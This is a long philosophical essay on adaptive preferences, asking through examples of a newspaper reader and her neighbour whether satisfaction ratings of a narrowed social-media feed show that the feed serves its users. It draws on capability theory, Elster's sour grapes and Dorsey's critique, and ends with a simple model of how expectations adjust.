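Premise 1 is easy to accept when the stakes are high. If the reader hears about the closure of her daughter's school only after the council has voted, she has lost the chance to speak against it, however much she enjoyed her clips that week. Most preferentists would agree, since she would surely have wanted to know. The premise is harder to defend when the loss is only a matter of style, as when her feed swaps long film reviews for short ones.

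Premise 2 requires a minimum, and a sensible one for local news would be quite low. The reader needs to hear of decisions that affect her early enough to respond, which doesn't require several reports a day. Her feed could therefore lose most of its local reports, and so count as narrowed, while still giving her all the local news she ought to have.

The most doubtful point is whether the feed can push her below even this low minimum, because she can still open the newspaper's page. Ratti and Graves use the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that turn a theoretical possibility into a real one. A bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. To use the newspaper's page, the reader needs a reason to look at it. The reports in her feed used to give her one, but she has none now if she doesn't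 know that the closure is under discussion. If she has started getting the newspaper in print, or the school writes to parents, premise 3 is false in her case. It may still be true of the neighbour, who has no children and never reads the paper. A platform can't tell which of them is badly off from their feeds alone.

The fourth premise is a psychological claim, and it needs evidence from feeds as well as from panel studies of people who fall into poverty. The reader is only loosely comparable to Sen's satisfied poor man, who has lived with propaganda or cultural pressure for years. The reader's feed has been changing for only one year, and he remembers a different one. The neighbour is more like the village women, since she has known no other kind of feed.

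Premise 5 holds for a single star rating, but it might fail for a better survey, such as one that asks whether anything is missing from the feed. A reader with lowered expectations could well mention the local reports, though a reader with sour grapes, or one who never noticed the reports disappear, would not.

The argument is therefore sound for some users and some kinds of content, but it doesn't show that the reader's feed is bad for her. Her rating of 4 may still be some evidence that the feed serves her, since users who have enough may give high ratings more often than users who don't.

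### Whether a thin feed is a deprivation

One obvious objection is that getting too little from a feed is nothing like going hungry or being unable to read. Sen and Nussbaum wrote about people who lacked food, safety and clean water. Such people are clearly badly off, so when they say they are satisfied, it is reasonable to look for an explanation. It is less obvious that a woman with a feed full of clips is badly off. Her satisfaction may be one of the few clues to whether she is, so a critic who discounts it needs other evidence that she is being harmed.

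A defender can reply that the capability approach has always covered more than bare survival. Sen borrows Adam Smith's example of being able to appear in public without shame, which requires different clothes in different societies. Being able to follow local affairs might likewise require different things in a town where most people get news from feeds than in one where everyone reads the paper. Ratti and Graves add that social media can affect affiliation by shaping people's relationships and even their idea of what a relationship is.

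This reply works for some content, such as flood warnings, vaccine information and school closure notices, which clearly relate to items on Nussbaum's list. Most of what a feed contains either has no such connection or relates to play, which is also on the list and which clips may serve very well.

Nussbaum's cases also involve a wrong, which is harder to find in a feed. Jayamma, for example, worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work, and she accepted this as the way things were. On Nussbaum's account, women in her position had to realise first that their situation was bad and then that they had a right to a better one. The newspaper reader might well take the first step if someone showed her what had disappeared from her feed. But it is far from clear that she has a right to local reports in a private company's free feed.

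### Who decides what is too little

Even where a minimum makes sense, somebody has to set it. If a platform sets it, a private company decides what millions of people ought to know, and if a government does, it gains influence over what they read. Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum's own thresholds are unclear, and unclear thresholds give wide discretion to whoever applies them.

Nussbaum does not want experts to draw up the list alone. She revised hers after discussions with academics from different cultures and with women's groups, which she tried to keep free of hierarchy and intimidation. She rejects what she calls platonism, the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good. People's desires count for a little in her justification of the list, and she takes their agreement on it as a sign that the list is on the right track.

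But people who help to write a list may have adapted too. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* raises this problem for versions of the capability approach that amount to giving people what they desire. A panel of users who had only seen feeds of clips might set the minimum for local news at zero. Khader's method of deliberating with people about what they need would help only if the panel had first spent time with feeds that include local news as well.

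A platform that relies on satisfaction scores is still deciding what feeds should contain, and this decision favours whatever users have got used to. Platforms already set some standards of their own, as YouTube does for news and medicine, so the practical dispute is about how much to decide this way and who should have a say. The easiest standards to defend are a short list of things users can check for themselves, such as whether they heard about a public consultation before it closed.

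### Discounting what people say

The objection from disrespect is the most serious, because it concerns how the argument treats the people it is meant to help. Many disabled people say they are happy to be disabled, and others often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this diagnosis is usually unjustified, and that it wrongs disabled people as witnesses, because others disbelieve them out of prejudice about what their lives must be like. Someone who is sure that disability is bad can treat every cheerful report as a further sign of adaptation, so no report could change his mind. A critic who is sure that clips are rubbish could treat the reader's 4 the same way.

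Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, identifies two kinds of respect that are at risk. Primary recognition respect means leaving people free to live by their own convictions. Nussbaum shows it, because she wants people to have capabilities but doesn't force anyone to use them. Secondary recognition respect is harder for her to show, since she doesn't recognise as valuable any preference that conflicts with her list of capabilities. Similarly, a platform could let the reader scroll past its council reports and still treat her liking for clips as a defect.

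The objection does not prove that nobody has adapted, since a diagnosis can be insulting and true. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related criticism of Khader, who denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy partly because saying so would lead to objectionable policies. Whether they lack autonomy is a separate question from what it would be decent or useful to tell them.

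Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a way to avoid some of the insult. A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests or to just policy, and it is irrational only in the first case. A regulator could therefore decline to base rules for feeds on the reader's rating of 4 without implying that her judgement is faulty. But this raises a problem for the present view, because if her rating is a poor guide only to policy, it may still be good evidence that the feed is good for her.

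Terlazzo wants an account that shows people both kinds of respect. Such an account could set requirements for the options a person has, but not for the one she prefers. A critic would then have to ask whether the reader knew about a feed with local reports and could easily have switched to it. If so, and she chose the clips, her rating of 4 should count in full, whatever anyone else thinks of clips. The neighbour has never had that choice, and a critic can point this out without faulting her taste.

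## The view that the fault lies in how the preference was formed

On a third view, the problem is how the reader came to like the clips, whatever their quality. If she likes them only because her feed stopped showing her much else, the narrowing produced her contentment, so the platform can't use that contentment to show that the narrowing did her no harm.

Elster's *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) put this argument to utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Suppose a farmer fences the fox out of the vineyard. A utilitarian would say the fox loses nothing, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already convinced that he would never get them. He would have called them sour however sweet they were, so his opinion is no evidence about the grapes. Later critics usually discuss the reworked version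 of the essay in Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

### Behind the fox's back

People find it very hard to live with wanting many things they can't have. Elster thinks one way out of this tension is a process that goes on "behind my back". Something like a drive relieves the fox's frustration by changing what he wants. He doesn't decide to look down on grapes, and he is aware only of the result.

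Elster calls the deliberate alternative to adaptation character planning, and his examples include Stoics and Buddhists. A planner notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. She can aim to want exactly what she can get, whereas adaptation tends to change people's wants more than necessary. She also tries to think better of what she has, while adaptation usually makes people think worse of what they lack. For example, a suitor might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down, or plan by learning to appreciate the one who accepted him. Because these differences are only tendencies, one generally has to know how a want came about to tell planning from adaptation, and satisfaction surveys don't collect that information.

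Adaptation also differs from learning. Sen imagined a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to like it there. Elster asks whether the labourer would have learned what city life offers or merely got used to it. Moving back to the country wouldn't by itself undo a preference based on learning. But if he had only got used to the city, he would get used to the country again, and would always prefer wherever he was living. A government couldn't learn from his preferences where he would be better off. Likewise, a platform couldn't learn which feed is better from users who come to prefer whatever feed they have. Elster allows that someone who could measure how satisfied people are might still compare contented city-dwellers with contented country-dwellers, but he thinks that method has more serious problems.

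People sometimes restrict their own options deliberately. A student who mutes every news source before her exams narrows her feed to suit a preference she already has, whereas an adapted user's preference is a result of her narrow feed. Elster warns that a restriction may come to sustain the preference that led to it, so six months after her exams the student may not miss the news. The newspaper reader is between these two cases because she helped narrow her feed by lingering on clips, but did so unintentionally.

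Elster uses the word "manipulation" only for cases in which other people deliberately shape someone's wants. The platform's gain from her being content with clips is therefore not enough to show that it manipulated her. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but in his view the subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, not because the rulers benefit.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, finds "manipulation" a poor fit for feeds because standard accounts of it require an intention, and it is hard to say whose intention that would be. Perhaps nobody at the company foresaw the effect, and philosophers disagree about whether a company or an algorithm can intend anything. Graff imagines a system that shows a woman photos of her friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learned that users like her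 tend to click at that point. Nobody planned this, but the company's benefit helps explain what she sees, and so perhaps what she comes to want. Graff objects that such platforms predictably put their users' autonomy at risk when they could refrain. Intention makes no difference to the value of a survey answer, because a taste that the system produced is weak evidence in the system's favour whether or not anyone intended it.

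### Testing a preference

The contrast between learning and adaptation leads to much the same test as Khader's definition. The test is to bring the option back and see whether the old preference returns. If the reader's preference for clips was sour grapes, she would probably soon read about the council again. Breakey explains that such reversals can be quick because the person never really stopped wanting the thing. She got into the habit of dwelling on its faults, and she can drop the habit as soon as the thing becomes available. If she had instead discovered that she enjoys clips more, the return of the council reports would make little difference to her.

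The test can mislead in both directions. Elster points out that addictions can be irreversible too, so a taste for clips that survives the return of the reports may not come from learning. People may also be less content at first when an option returns. *The American Soldier* (1949), a study of US servicemen, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought good chances had raised hopes too high. Elster suggests that once promotion was common and fair enough, men who had suppressed the wish for it began to feel it again. A feed that brought back good local reports might likewise get lower ratings for a while, because its users had started to want something from it.

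Elster also asks whether the person was free to do otherwise. If the reader wants clips, can have them and can just as easily do without them, a lack of alternatives can't have produced her preference. The preference may still have disreputable origins, but it isn't adaptive. Elster adds that she must know she is free, which matters a great deal for feeds. The reader has always been able to open the newspaper's own page. She passes Elster's test if she knew that and watched clips anyway, but not if she wrongly assumed that the reports were no longer available.

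Failing this test doesn't prove that she adapted, since people with no alternatives may like what they have on its merits. Elster therefore also looks at whether she wants things she can't get. A user who gives her feed a 4 but complains that it never has any cycling news evidently hasn't adjusted all her wants to what the feed offers. Her 4 deserves more trust than a 5 from someone who can't think of anything to add.

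His remaining test compares rankings before and after a change in what is available. Let S₁ and S₂ be a person's option sets at two times, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for "she strictly prefers" under each. Elster tentatively proposes that her preferences are autonomous only if there are no two things x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A change of options may leave a person indifferent between things she used to rank, or lead her to rank things she used to be indifferent between, but it shouldn't reverse a ranking. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but losing them gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries. Elster gives the example of a man who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who once inside would rather be a guard than a free civilian.

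In the earlier example, the council report and the clip changed places in the reader's predicted ratings. If those predictions reflect her ranking, her ranking has reversed. But it would also have reversed if she had learned to enjoy clips, so this test is useful only to someone who has already ruled out learning.

| | Would a taste for reports return with the reports? | Did she know she could have them? | Has her ranking reversed? |
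|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with sour grapes | Probably, and soon | No | Probably |
| Reader with lowered expectations | She never lost it | Perhaps | No |
| Neighbour who never saw a report | She had none to lose | No | She had no earlier ranking |
| Reader who learned to enjoy clips | No | Yes | Yes, through learning |

By these tests, a reader with lowered expectations doesn't have an adaptive preference. She ranks feeds as she always did but is more pleased with the worse one. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, mentions that patients with a permanent colostomy report higher well-being than patients with a temporary one, but would still prefer to live without one. Enoch doesn't count this as an adaptive preference either. Ratings from such people may well be too high, but this view can't explain what is wrong with them, because the fault isn't in how the preferences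 formed.

### Grapes nobody saw

The neighbour fits Elster's account even less well. LibreTexts summarises the process he describes as a non-conscious reaction to the pain of a desire that one can't fulfil. She never wanted local reports in her feed, so she feels no such pain, and her liking for clips doesn't protect her from anything. The same is true of the reader if the reports thinned out without her noticing. When a ranking model leaves out a post that the user never knew about, there is no pain of this kind for Elster's process to relieve.

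Later writers use the term "adaptive preference" more broadly. Enoch observes that cases of oppression have become central to the discussion, though it isn't clear that Elster's own account covers them. One example is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. The only surroundings she has ever known have shaped what she wants. In that one respect the neighbour is more like this woman than like the fox, though the neighbour has far less at stake.

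The neighbour's preferences are in better order than the fox's, because she is only ignorant and has not deceived herself. She likes clips because they are funny, she has told herself nothing false about local news, and trying a different feed might be enough to change her mind. Elster would call that change learning, and he would give her new opinion more weight than her old one because she would then know both kinds of feed.

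But the fox has seen the grapes and used to want them. Unlike the neighbour, who has no earlier want to recover, he may come to want them again, and a friend who remembers that he once did might guess why he now talks about them so bitterly.

Their ratings also go wrong in different ways. If a survey asked the reader with sour grapes about local reports, she would mislead the platform by answering that they aren't worth having. The neighbour's 4 is a fair rating of what she has seen, but it is no evidence about local reports, and the platform would be wrong to assume that she had compared her feed with them. Unawareness is therefore the lesser defect for a single user, but it may do more damage across a whole platform because it is probably more common.

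### Influence that has to stay hidden

People form nearly all their tastes without noticing. The reader didn't choose to like local news, either. Perhaps she came to like it because her father read the paper aloud at breakfast. If a preference is suspect whenever someone formed it without noticing, her old liking for council reports is as suspect as her new liking for clips, and so is nearly everything else that people want.

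Elster has trouble answering this because he never says what a well-formed preference is. He admits in the essay that he has no criterion of autonomy, and in the book he treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever is left after excluding the bad ways of forming desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those ways are bad.

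Elster also can't simply say that adaptation is bad because it is unconscious. People come to want food and sleep without consciously planning to, and nobody thinks that eating shows a lack of autonomy. Asking which desires a person wants to have doesn't help, because those higher-order desires may also have been formed in a bad way. Colburn borrows the case of a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't hate it, because she was brought up to be obedient.

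On Colburn's own account, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and covert influence undermines it. A preference is under covert influence when its explanation could not explain it if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and a woman in the audience comes out wanting some. If she learns what happened, she may find another reason to want ice cream, or she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer fully explain a preference that she sincerely holds. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. A hungry man's desire for dinner is different, because he can know that hunger explains it and still want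 dinner just as much.

This answers the objection. The reader could learn that her love of local news began at her father's breakfast table and keep it. But she could hardly go on thinking local news trivial if she knew she thought so only because she believed the platform had dropped it. Colburn's answer also limits what critics of feeds can object to, however. If she likes clips because she has watched hundreds and now gets the jokes, she can know this and still like them as much. A taste that grew through mere exposure isn't covert, and exposure may well explain much of how feeds change people's tastes.

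The neighbour is an awkward case for this definition. She has no wish for local reports because she doesn't know that a feed could carry them. She can't be aware of that explanation while it remains true, since becoming aware of it would end her ignorance. Taken literally, the definition would make her a victim of covert influence, but it would also make everyone a victim with respect to anything they have never heard of. It is more sensible to apply the definition only to preferences that people have. Her liking for clips is then her own, and she has made no decision about local reports.

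Breakey answers the worry about unnoticed tastes differently, arguing that awareness comes in degrees. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is already shaping his own wants, even if he is far from being a practising Stoic. Bruckner's test also accepts tastes that formed unnoticed, if the person would endorse them on reflection.

### Tastes that a feed brings to light

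Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, considers how ranking affects authenticity, which for Brown includes acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. Feeds often make it harder to act on such desires, because they rely on behaviour, which doesn't show whether a user endorses what she is doing. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without any incentive, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently spend time on their phones in ways they don't endorse.

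Brown's remedy includes surveys, provided that platforms ask the right questions. A question about satisfaction may not be one of them, because the newspaper reader could find a clip satisfying, give it a 4, and still wish she spent her evenings on something else.

Brown finds that feeds can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. If Netflix had then asked her to rate such series, she might well have rated them highly, and it would be perverse to discount her answers because an algorithm had prompted the interest. She had thought about it and knew how the idea had come to her, so the influence wasn't covert in Colburn's sense. Unlike the reader's feed, her recommendations also showed her something she hadn't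 known to look for. Brown worries that users would lose such discoveries if platforms showed them only what they asked for.

Reflection can also go wrong, because users seldom know why their feed shows them particular posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed is full of posts meant for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives, but the system selected the posts based only on the part of London she lives in. The newspaper reader could make a similar mistake, inferring from a feed with no local news that she must not care much about it, and then answering the next survey accordingly.

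### Whether injustice makes the difference

Enoch narrows the charge in another way, by asking which alternative the person ranks the thing above. He describes a teenager who would love to compose music but lacks the talent and becomes a philosopher instead. If she always ranked philosophy above law, that preference is not adaptive. A preference for philosophy over composing is adaptive if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer. Enoch also excludes people who pass up an option because it is too much trouble but value it no less. The reader may stick to clips because the newspaper's page is slow and full of pop-ups, and still think as highly of its reports.

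Enoch argues that, among the remaining preferences, those that injustice helped to cause lack autonomy. He thinks this affects how much satisfying them adds to a person's well-being and how strong the reasons against interfering with them are. His account therefore does not imply that most unnoticed tastes lack autonomy. Nor does it imply this about the newspaper reader's preference, unless the platform wronged her by letting the reports disappear.

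Suppose instead that the mayor had pressed the platform to bury reports that criticised the council. An injustice would then have shaped the reader's contentment, and Enoch could say that her contentment lacked autonomy. The injustice would also give her a complaint against the mayor, and it might give a regulator a reason to step in. But if she still came to dismiss local news by deciding that she didn't want what she thought she couldn't get, her rating of 4 would be as poor a guide as before to whether she was better off without the reports.

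## The view that adaptation is beside the point

On a fourth view, if there is something bad about a preference that adapted to what a person could get, the adaptation isn't what makes it bad. A mayor who pressed the platform to bury critical reports would wrong the reader even if the reader never stopped wanting them. If the reader became content without them, her contentment wouldn't create the wrong, and it isn't obvious that it would make the wrong any worse. On this view, critics who focus on how users came to like their feeds have misidentified the problem.

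*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, by the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2018), defends this view. Philosophers usually give people's preferences some weight in working out what is moral, just or good for a person. Many treat adaptive preferences as exceptions and adjust their theories accordingly. Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad.

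### Faith and the pill

In a story from Dorsey's 2021 book, retold by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, a woman called Faith wants to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently change her values so that she would rather be a respected Air Force pilot who never goes into space. Dorsey hopes readers will agree that taking the pill would be imprudent. He uses the story to argue that it is less in people's self-interest to change their preferences than to satisfy the ones they have.

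The story also shows why adaptation is the wrong thing to blame. Faith could have become an astronaut, so her new preference would not be an adjustment to anything out of her reach, yet taking the pill still looks like a mistake. Suppose instead that a heart defect rules her out of spaceflight for good, and she takes the pill to stop pining for a career she can't have. Her preference for flying planes is then adaptive, but it looks sensible. The difference is that in Dorsey's version, the pill deprives her of a life she prefers and could have had.

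A critic might answer that Faith takes the pill knowingly, and that adaptation is bad when it happens without the person's knowledge. But then the fault lies in the secrecy, which can occur without adaptation. Colburn's woman in the cinema could have had any dessert she liked, yet the hidden frames still compromised her wish for ice cream. The same is true of injustice, which was Enoch's condition. If the mayor paid the platform to fill the reader's feed with posts flattering him and she came to admire him, an injustice would have shaped her opinion although nothing had become unavailable. Nussbaum's concern was the loss of a central capability, which doesn't require adaptation either. Someone who always found local news dull and scrolled past it can be as ignorant of a school closure as someone who adapted to a feed without it.

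These accounts start from the suspicion that there is something wrong with wanting only what one can get. Without a further condition, they imply that there is something wrong with a child who stops wanting to fly. But an added condition seems to explain the fault by itself, so the accounts no longer rely on the original suspicion.

That doesn't finish the argument, because some factors matter only in combination with others, as a spark matters only where there is gas. Perhaps injustice is worse for people who have adapted to it. Two women on the same street might both lose their local reports because of the mayor. One is furious and goes to the council meeting, while the other is content and stays at home. If the contented woman is worse off, it is because she misses her chance to object, and she would also have missed it if she had been working late. To refute Dorsey, a critic needs a case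 in which the person who has adapted is worse off and no such loss explains why.

### Reasoning from what one can't have

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari (2021) agrees that many adaptive preferences are harmless but argues that some contain a specific error in reasoning, in which people change the content of the reasons behind their preference.

The argument separates a person's judgements of options in particular respects from her overall judgement of what to choose. A woman buying a car may compare two models on fuel efficiency and interior elegance before she decides between them. If the more efficient model goes off sale, she has a good reason to stop trying to buy it, but no reason to decide that it was less efficient than she thought. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* adds that she has no reason to care less about efficiency either. She cared about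 it because of her long commute, which hasn't changed.

On this account, the reader with sour grapes may reasonably stop looking for council reports in her feed once she believes they are gone. Her mistake is to conclude that they were trivial, since their absence is no evidence of what was in them. She would make the same kind of mistake if she decided that keeping informed matters less than being amused, even though she still lives in the town and her daughter still goes to the school.

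Eftekhari has identified a real fault, and the account rightly doesn't attribute it to the child who gives up on flying without deciding that flying would be dull. But the account only partly answers Dorsey. The reader's error is to let an irrelevant fact change her opinion of something's quality, and people do that even when every option is available to them. For example, a buyer might decide that her car has the better engine because it is now hers. Dorsey can say that the fault is bad reasoning and that adaptation is only one of the situations in which it occurs.

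The account also applies to few feed users. If watching clips every night just dulled the reader's interest in the council, she didn't reason her way into the change, and the neighbour has made no error. Even a preference that rests on an error may not harm the person who holds it, as the fox may be happier because it isn't pining for the grapes.

In an abstract for the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Costella proposes that adapting is irrational if it leads someone to strictly prefer the opportunities in her reduced set of options to those in the larger set she started with. Costella calls this being "opportunity-pumped". Under this proposal, a reader can rationally like clips better than council reports, but she is irrational if she would rather have a feed that can't show her the reports than one that lets her scroll past them. However, people sometimes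 have good reason to want fewer options, as the student who muted the news before her exams did. So this proposal, too, needs something besides the change in preference to explain what is wrong.

### Before and after

Terlazzo argued in 2017 that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from a later standpoint and bad for her from an earlier one. The argument concerns transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about, as having a child often does. If such an experience leaves someone with an adaptive preference, getting what she now prefers may be better for her, as she now is, than getting what she would have wanted if things had gone differently. Before the experience, she may still have had good reason to avoid it, because a different transformative experience would have left her better off. Terlazzo holds that both claims are true on all the most widely defended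 theories of well-being.

Suppose the reader would have disliked a feed of clips a year ago, but now looks forward to it and finds reports on the council's budget boring. Replacing the clips with reports tonight would make the feed worse for her. But if the platform had kept the reports a year ago, she might have come to know the councillors by name and enjoy arguing about them, and that might have been even better for her. Her satisfaction rating of 4 helps the platform decide what to show her tonight, but it provides very little evidence about whether the platform should have changed her feed in the first place.

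Either feed would have shaped her, so the comparison is between two ways of changing. A year of watching clips is also a much smaller change than having a child, so the two standpoints probably differ less for most users than in Terlazzo's cases.

*The Desire Machine* explains why it is a problem to judge a change only by the desires people had before it or only by those they have after it. If people judged every change by their earlier desires, almost any change would look like a mistake, including giving up what they wanted as children. If they judged by their later desires, the ideal change would be a visit to an imaginary machine that makes them want whatever happens. Nothing would frustrate them again, and they would sink into lethargy. A platform that judged its ranking only by users' later satisfaction would have a mild form of this second problem, since it could raise its scores by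 changing what people like as well as by finding what they like.

The same paper examines an older proposal by Dorsey, that a person's good is determined by the evaluative beliefs that remain after an effort to make them coherent. His data are people's judgements of lives they have actually lived. The paper objects that someone who has just come out of the machine would judge her life to be excellent, and that each person has only one life to judge. The second objection is weaker for feeds, because a user can use several feeds in turn.

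*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more fitting it is, meaning the more desirable its object is for that person. In an invented example, a feed of clips that satisfies ten desires with a fittingness of 0.3 each adds 3 to the user's well-being, while a mixed feed that satisfies six at 0.6 each adds 3.6. Fittingness can differ between people, so a feed of nothing but chess may still score well for the chess player. Choosing the fittingness weights is no easier than setting a minimum for local news. But the weights depend on the posts' value to the user, not on how she came to want them, and Dorsey thinks critics should focus on this value.

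### Naming the defect

If Dorsey is right, a critic of the reader's feed should say what is wrong with it rather than discuss how she came to like it. Perhaps it didn't show her news of the school closure in time, or it replaced careful reports with hasty rewrites. Other people can check these charges without knowing how her tastes developed, and the charges would hold even if she had always loved clips. This discipline is useful because "they've just got used to it" can sound like a criticism of a feed when nobody has found anything wrong with it.

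*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position from an engineering problem. Developers often try to make AI systems act on their users' preferences, but preferences change. When users change their minds because they have learned something, a system can aim at what they would want if they knew more. But preferences can also drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then the new ones are no better informed than the old. A system that serves whatever users want now may end up manipulating them, and one that tries to serve both their earlier and later selves needs a way to weigh the two.

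Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want a system to aim at standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than at preferences. They think developers already do something like this with chatbots. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally enjoy them. Preferences remain useful as information about what people care about. A platform could follow the chatbot example by asking a reader how good her feed is as a source of local news. She might give it a 1 for that and still give it a 4 for satisfaction.

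A feed's role is harder to define than an assistant's, because people use it as a newspaper, a television and a way to keep up with friends, and what makes it good at one of these may make it bad at another. How preferences form also still matters under the proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that lets a person's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. By that standard, a platform could be at fault for how it changed its users' tastes, even if they ended up with excellent feeds. Dorsey could agree, since manipulation is a defect that a critic can name. But the defect is in the platform's conduct, and it doesn't show that anything is wrong with what the users now want.

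### What adaptation does to the evidence

Someone can accept Dorsey's view that adapting never makes a preference bad and still want to know whether users have adapted before trusting a survey. A kitchen scale that slowly reset itself to zero under any load would be useless for weighing flour, even though it did the flour no harm. If users grow content with whatever feed they get, their ratings are unreliable in the same way, because the reader would have given a 4 with or without the reports.

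Dorsey's argument doesn't affect this reply. He is concerned with what makes preferences bad, whereas a platform cites its ratings as evidence, and how evidence came about always matters to what it shows. Eftekhari's point is more useful here than it was as a charge of irrationality, because it explains why the opinion of a reader with sour grapes is not evidence about the reports.

LibreTexts describes adaptation as a level of subjective well-being higher than a person's circumstances warrant. A critic may therefore need to know how good the reader's feed is before saying that she has adapted to it, and would then have no need of her rating. This objection is fair where there are other ways to check, as with the school closure, since a researcher can ask parents when they heard. It is less fair where the question is whether a feed is interesting or worth the time, because the platform has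 little evidence except what users report. A critic may also be able to detect adaptation without knowing how good the feed is, just as a cook can discover that a scale resets itself without knowing how much the flour weighs, by adding more and watching the reading.

Contentment may also be a benefit in itself. In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) argues that adapting to an illness makes it less severe, other things being equal, because it reduces suffering, which no plausible theory of well-being can ignore. A reader who has stopped missing the council reports gets a much smaller benefit, since she is spared some annoyance, and her rating of 4 accurately reflects this. The rating is misleading only if someone takes it to measure more than how she feels, as a platform does when it treats the rating as a sign that the feed is valuable to her.

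Adaptation also doesn't have to remove all the information in a preference. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) defends using people's overall preferences to measure freedom because they retain information about what the availability of an option contributes. The reader with lowered expectations, for example, still ranks feeds as she always did. How much satisfaction scores alone can show depends on how often people with poor feeds come to give the same scores as people with good ones.

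A follower of Dorsey could repeat the original argument that a rating is spoiled because it doesn't vary with the quality of the feed, and that adaptation is only one possible cause, along with careless tapping and politeness. But careless taps err in both directions and mostly cancel out in an average of millions of answers. Adaptation raises the ratings of whatever feed people already have, so a platform can't remove the error by surveying more people.

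## How much a satisfaction score shows if users adapt

How strongly the newspaper reader's score of 4 suggests that her feed serves her well depends on how far and how fast users' standards fall, and on how many users with poor feeds end up answering like users with good ones.

### Satisfaction as quality minus expectation

Lowered expectations are the easiest kind of adaptation to model. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a feed has a quality q on a scale from 0 to 10, by some stated standard such as how well it informs the reader about her town. She expects a quality of e, and her satisfaction s is the difference between the two. Each week her expectation closes a fixed share, a, of the gap between it and the quality she gets:

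sₜ = qₜ − eₜ

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + a·(qₜ − eₜ)

At first the feed's quality is 8, which is what she expects, so her satisfaction is 0. Then the platform changes its ranking, and quality drops to 5 and stays there. If a is 0.2, her satisfaction after t weeks is −3 × 0.8ᵗ.

| Weeks since the change | Quality | Expectation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.4 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.2 | −1.2 |
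| 10 | 5 | 5.3 | −0.3 |

The shortfall halves about every three weeks. After ten weeks it is 0.3 points, although the feed is still three points worse than it was. If she gives four stars to any feed that meets her expectations, she will soon give nearly four stars again.

Suppose the company tests the new ranking on half its users. Over the first two weeks, their satisfaction averages 2.7 points below everyone else's. In a survey after ten weeks, the difference is 0.3. If the company waited for users to settle in before measuring satisfaction, it would miss nearly all of the loss. Comparing the two groups at that point wouldn't reveal it, because users with the old ranking have a better feed but also expect more.

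In this model, short tests are accurate because they end before users have adapted. In practice, their results also reflect users' annoyance at any change and curiosity about anything new, which the model leaves out.

Short tests work much less well when a feed gets worse gradually, as the reader's did. Suppose quality falls by 0.06 a week for fifty weeks, the same three points in total. Each week the fall adds 0.06 to the shortfall and adaptation removes a fifth of the shortfall, so it never exceeds 0.3. If the company made fifty small changes and tested each separately, each test would have to detect a difference of 0.06.

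The results also depend on how far expectations adjust, and on whether the user notices the loss at all:

| After a sudden fall from 8 to 5 | Shortfall at first | Shortfall after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations don't adjust | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Expectations move towards 6.5 and no lower | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Expectations move all the way towards 5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| The user never notices the loss | 0 | 0 |

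If expectations adjust only halfway, a long test still detects more than half of the loss. If the user never notices the loss, neither a short test nor a long one detects any of it. A reader who assumes that the council had a quiet month thinks her feed is what she expected, so her satisfaction doesn't change even in the first week. Short tests can therefore detect a loss that users will later get used to, but not one they are unaware of. Modelling sour grapes would require another equation, because a reader with sour grapes changes her view of what makes a feed good.

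Likewise, if quality rose from 5 to 8, satisfaction would jump by three points and then fade. The score measures recent changes in quality and is almost no guide to its level. But a company that knew a and had every weekly score could work out how far quality had fallen. The first ten scores add up to −13.4, and a fifth of that, −2.7, is the change in her expectation. Adding the latest score, −0.3, gives the full fall of three points.

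### What one satisfied answer is worth

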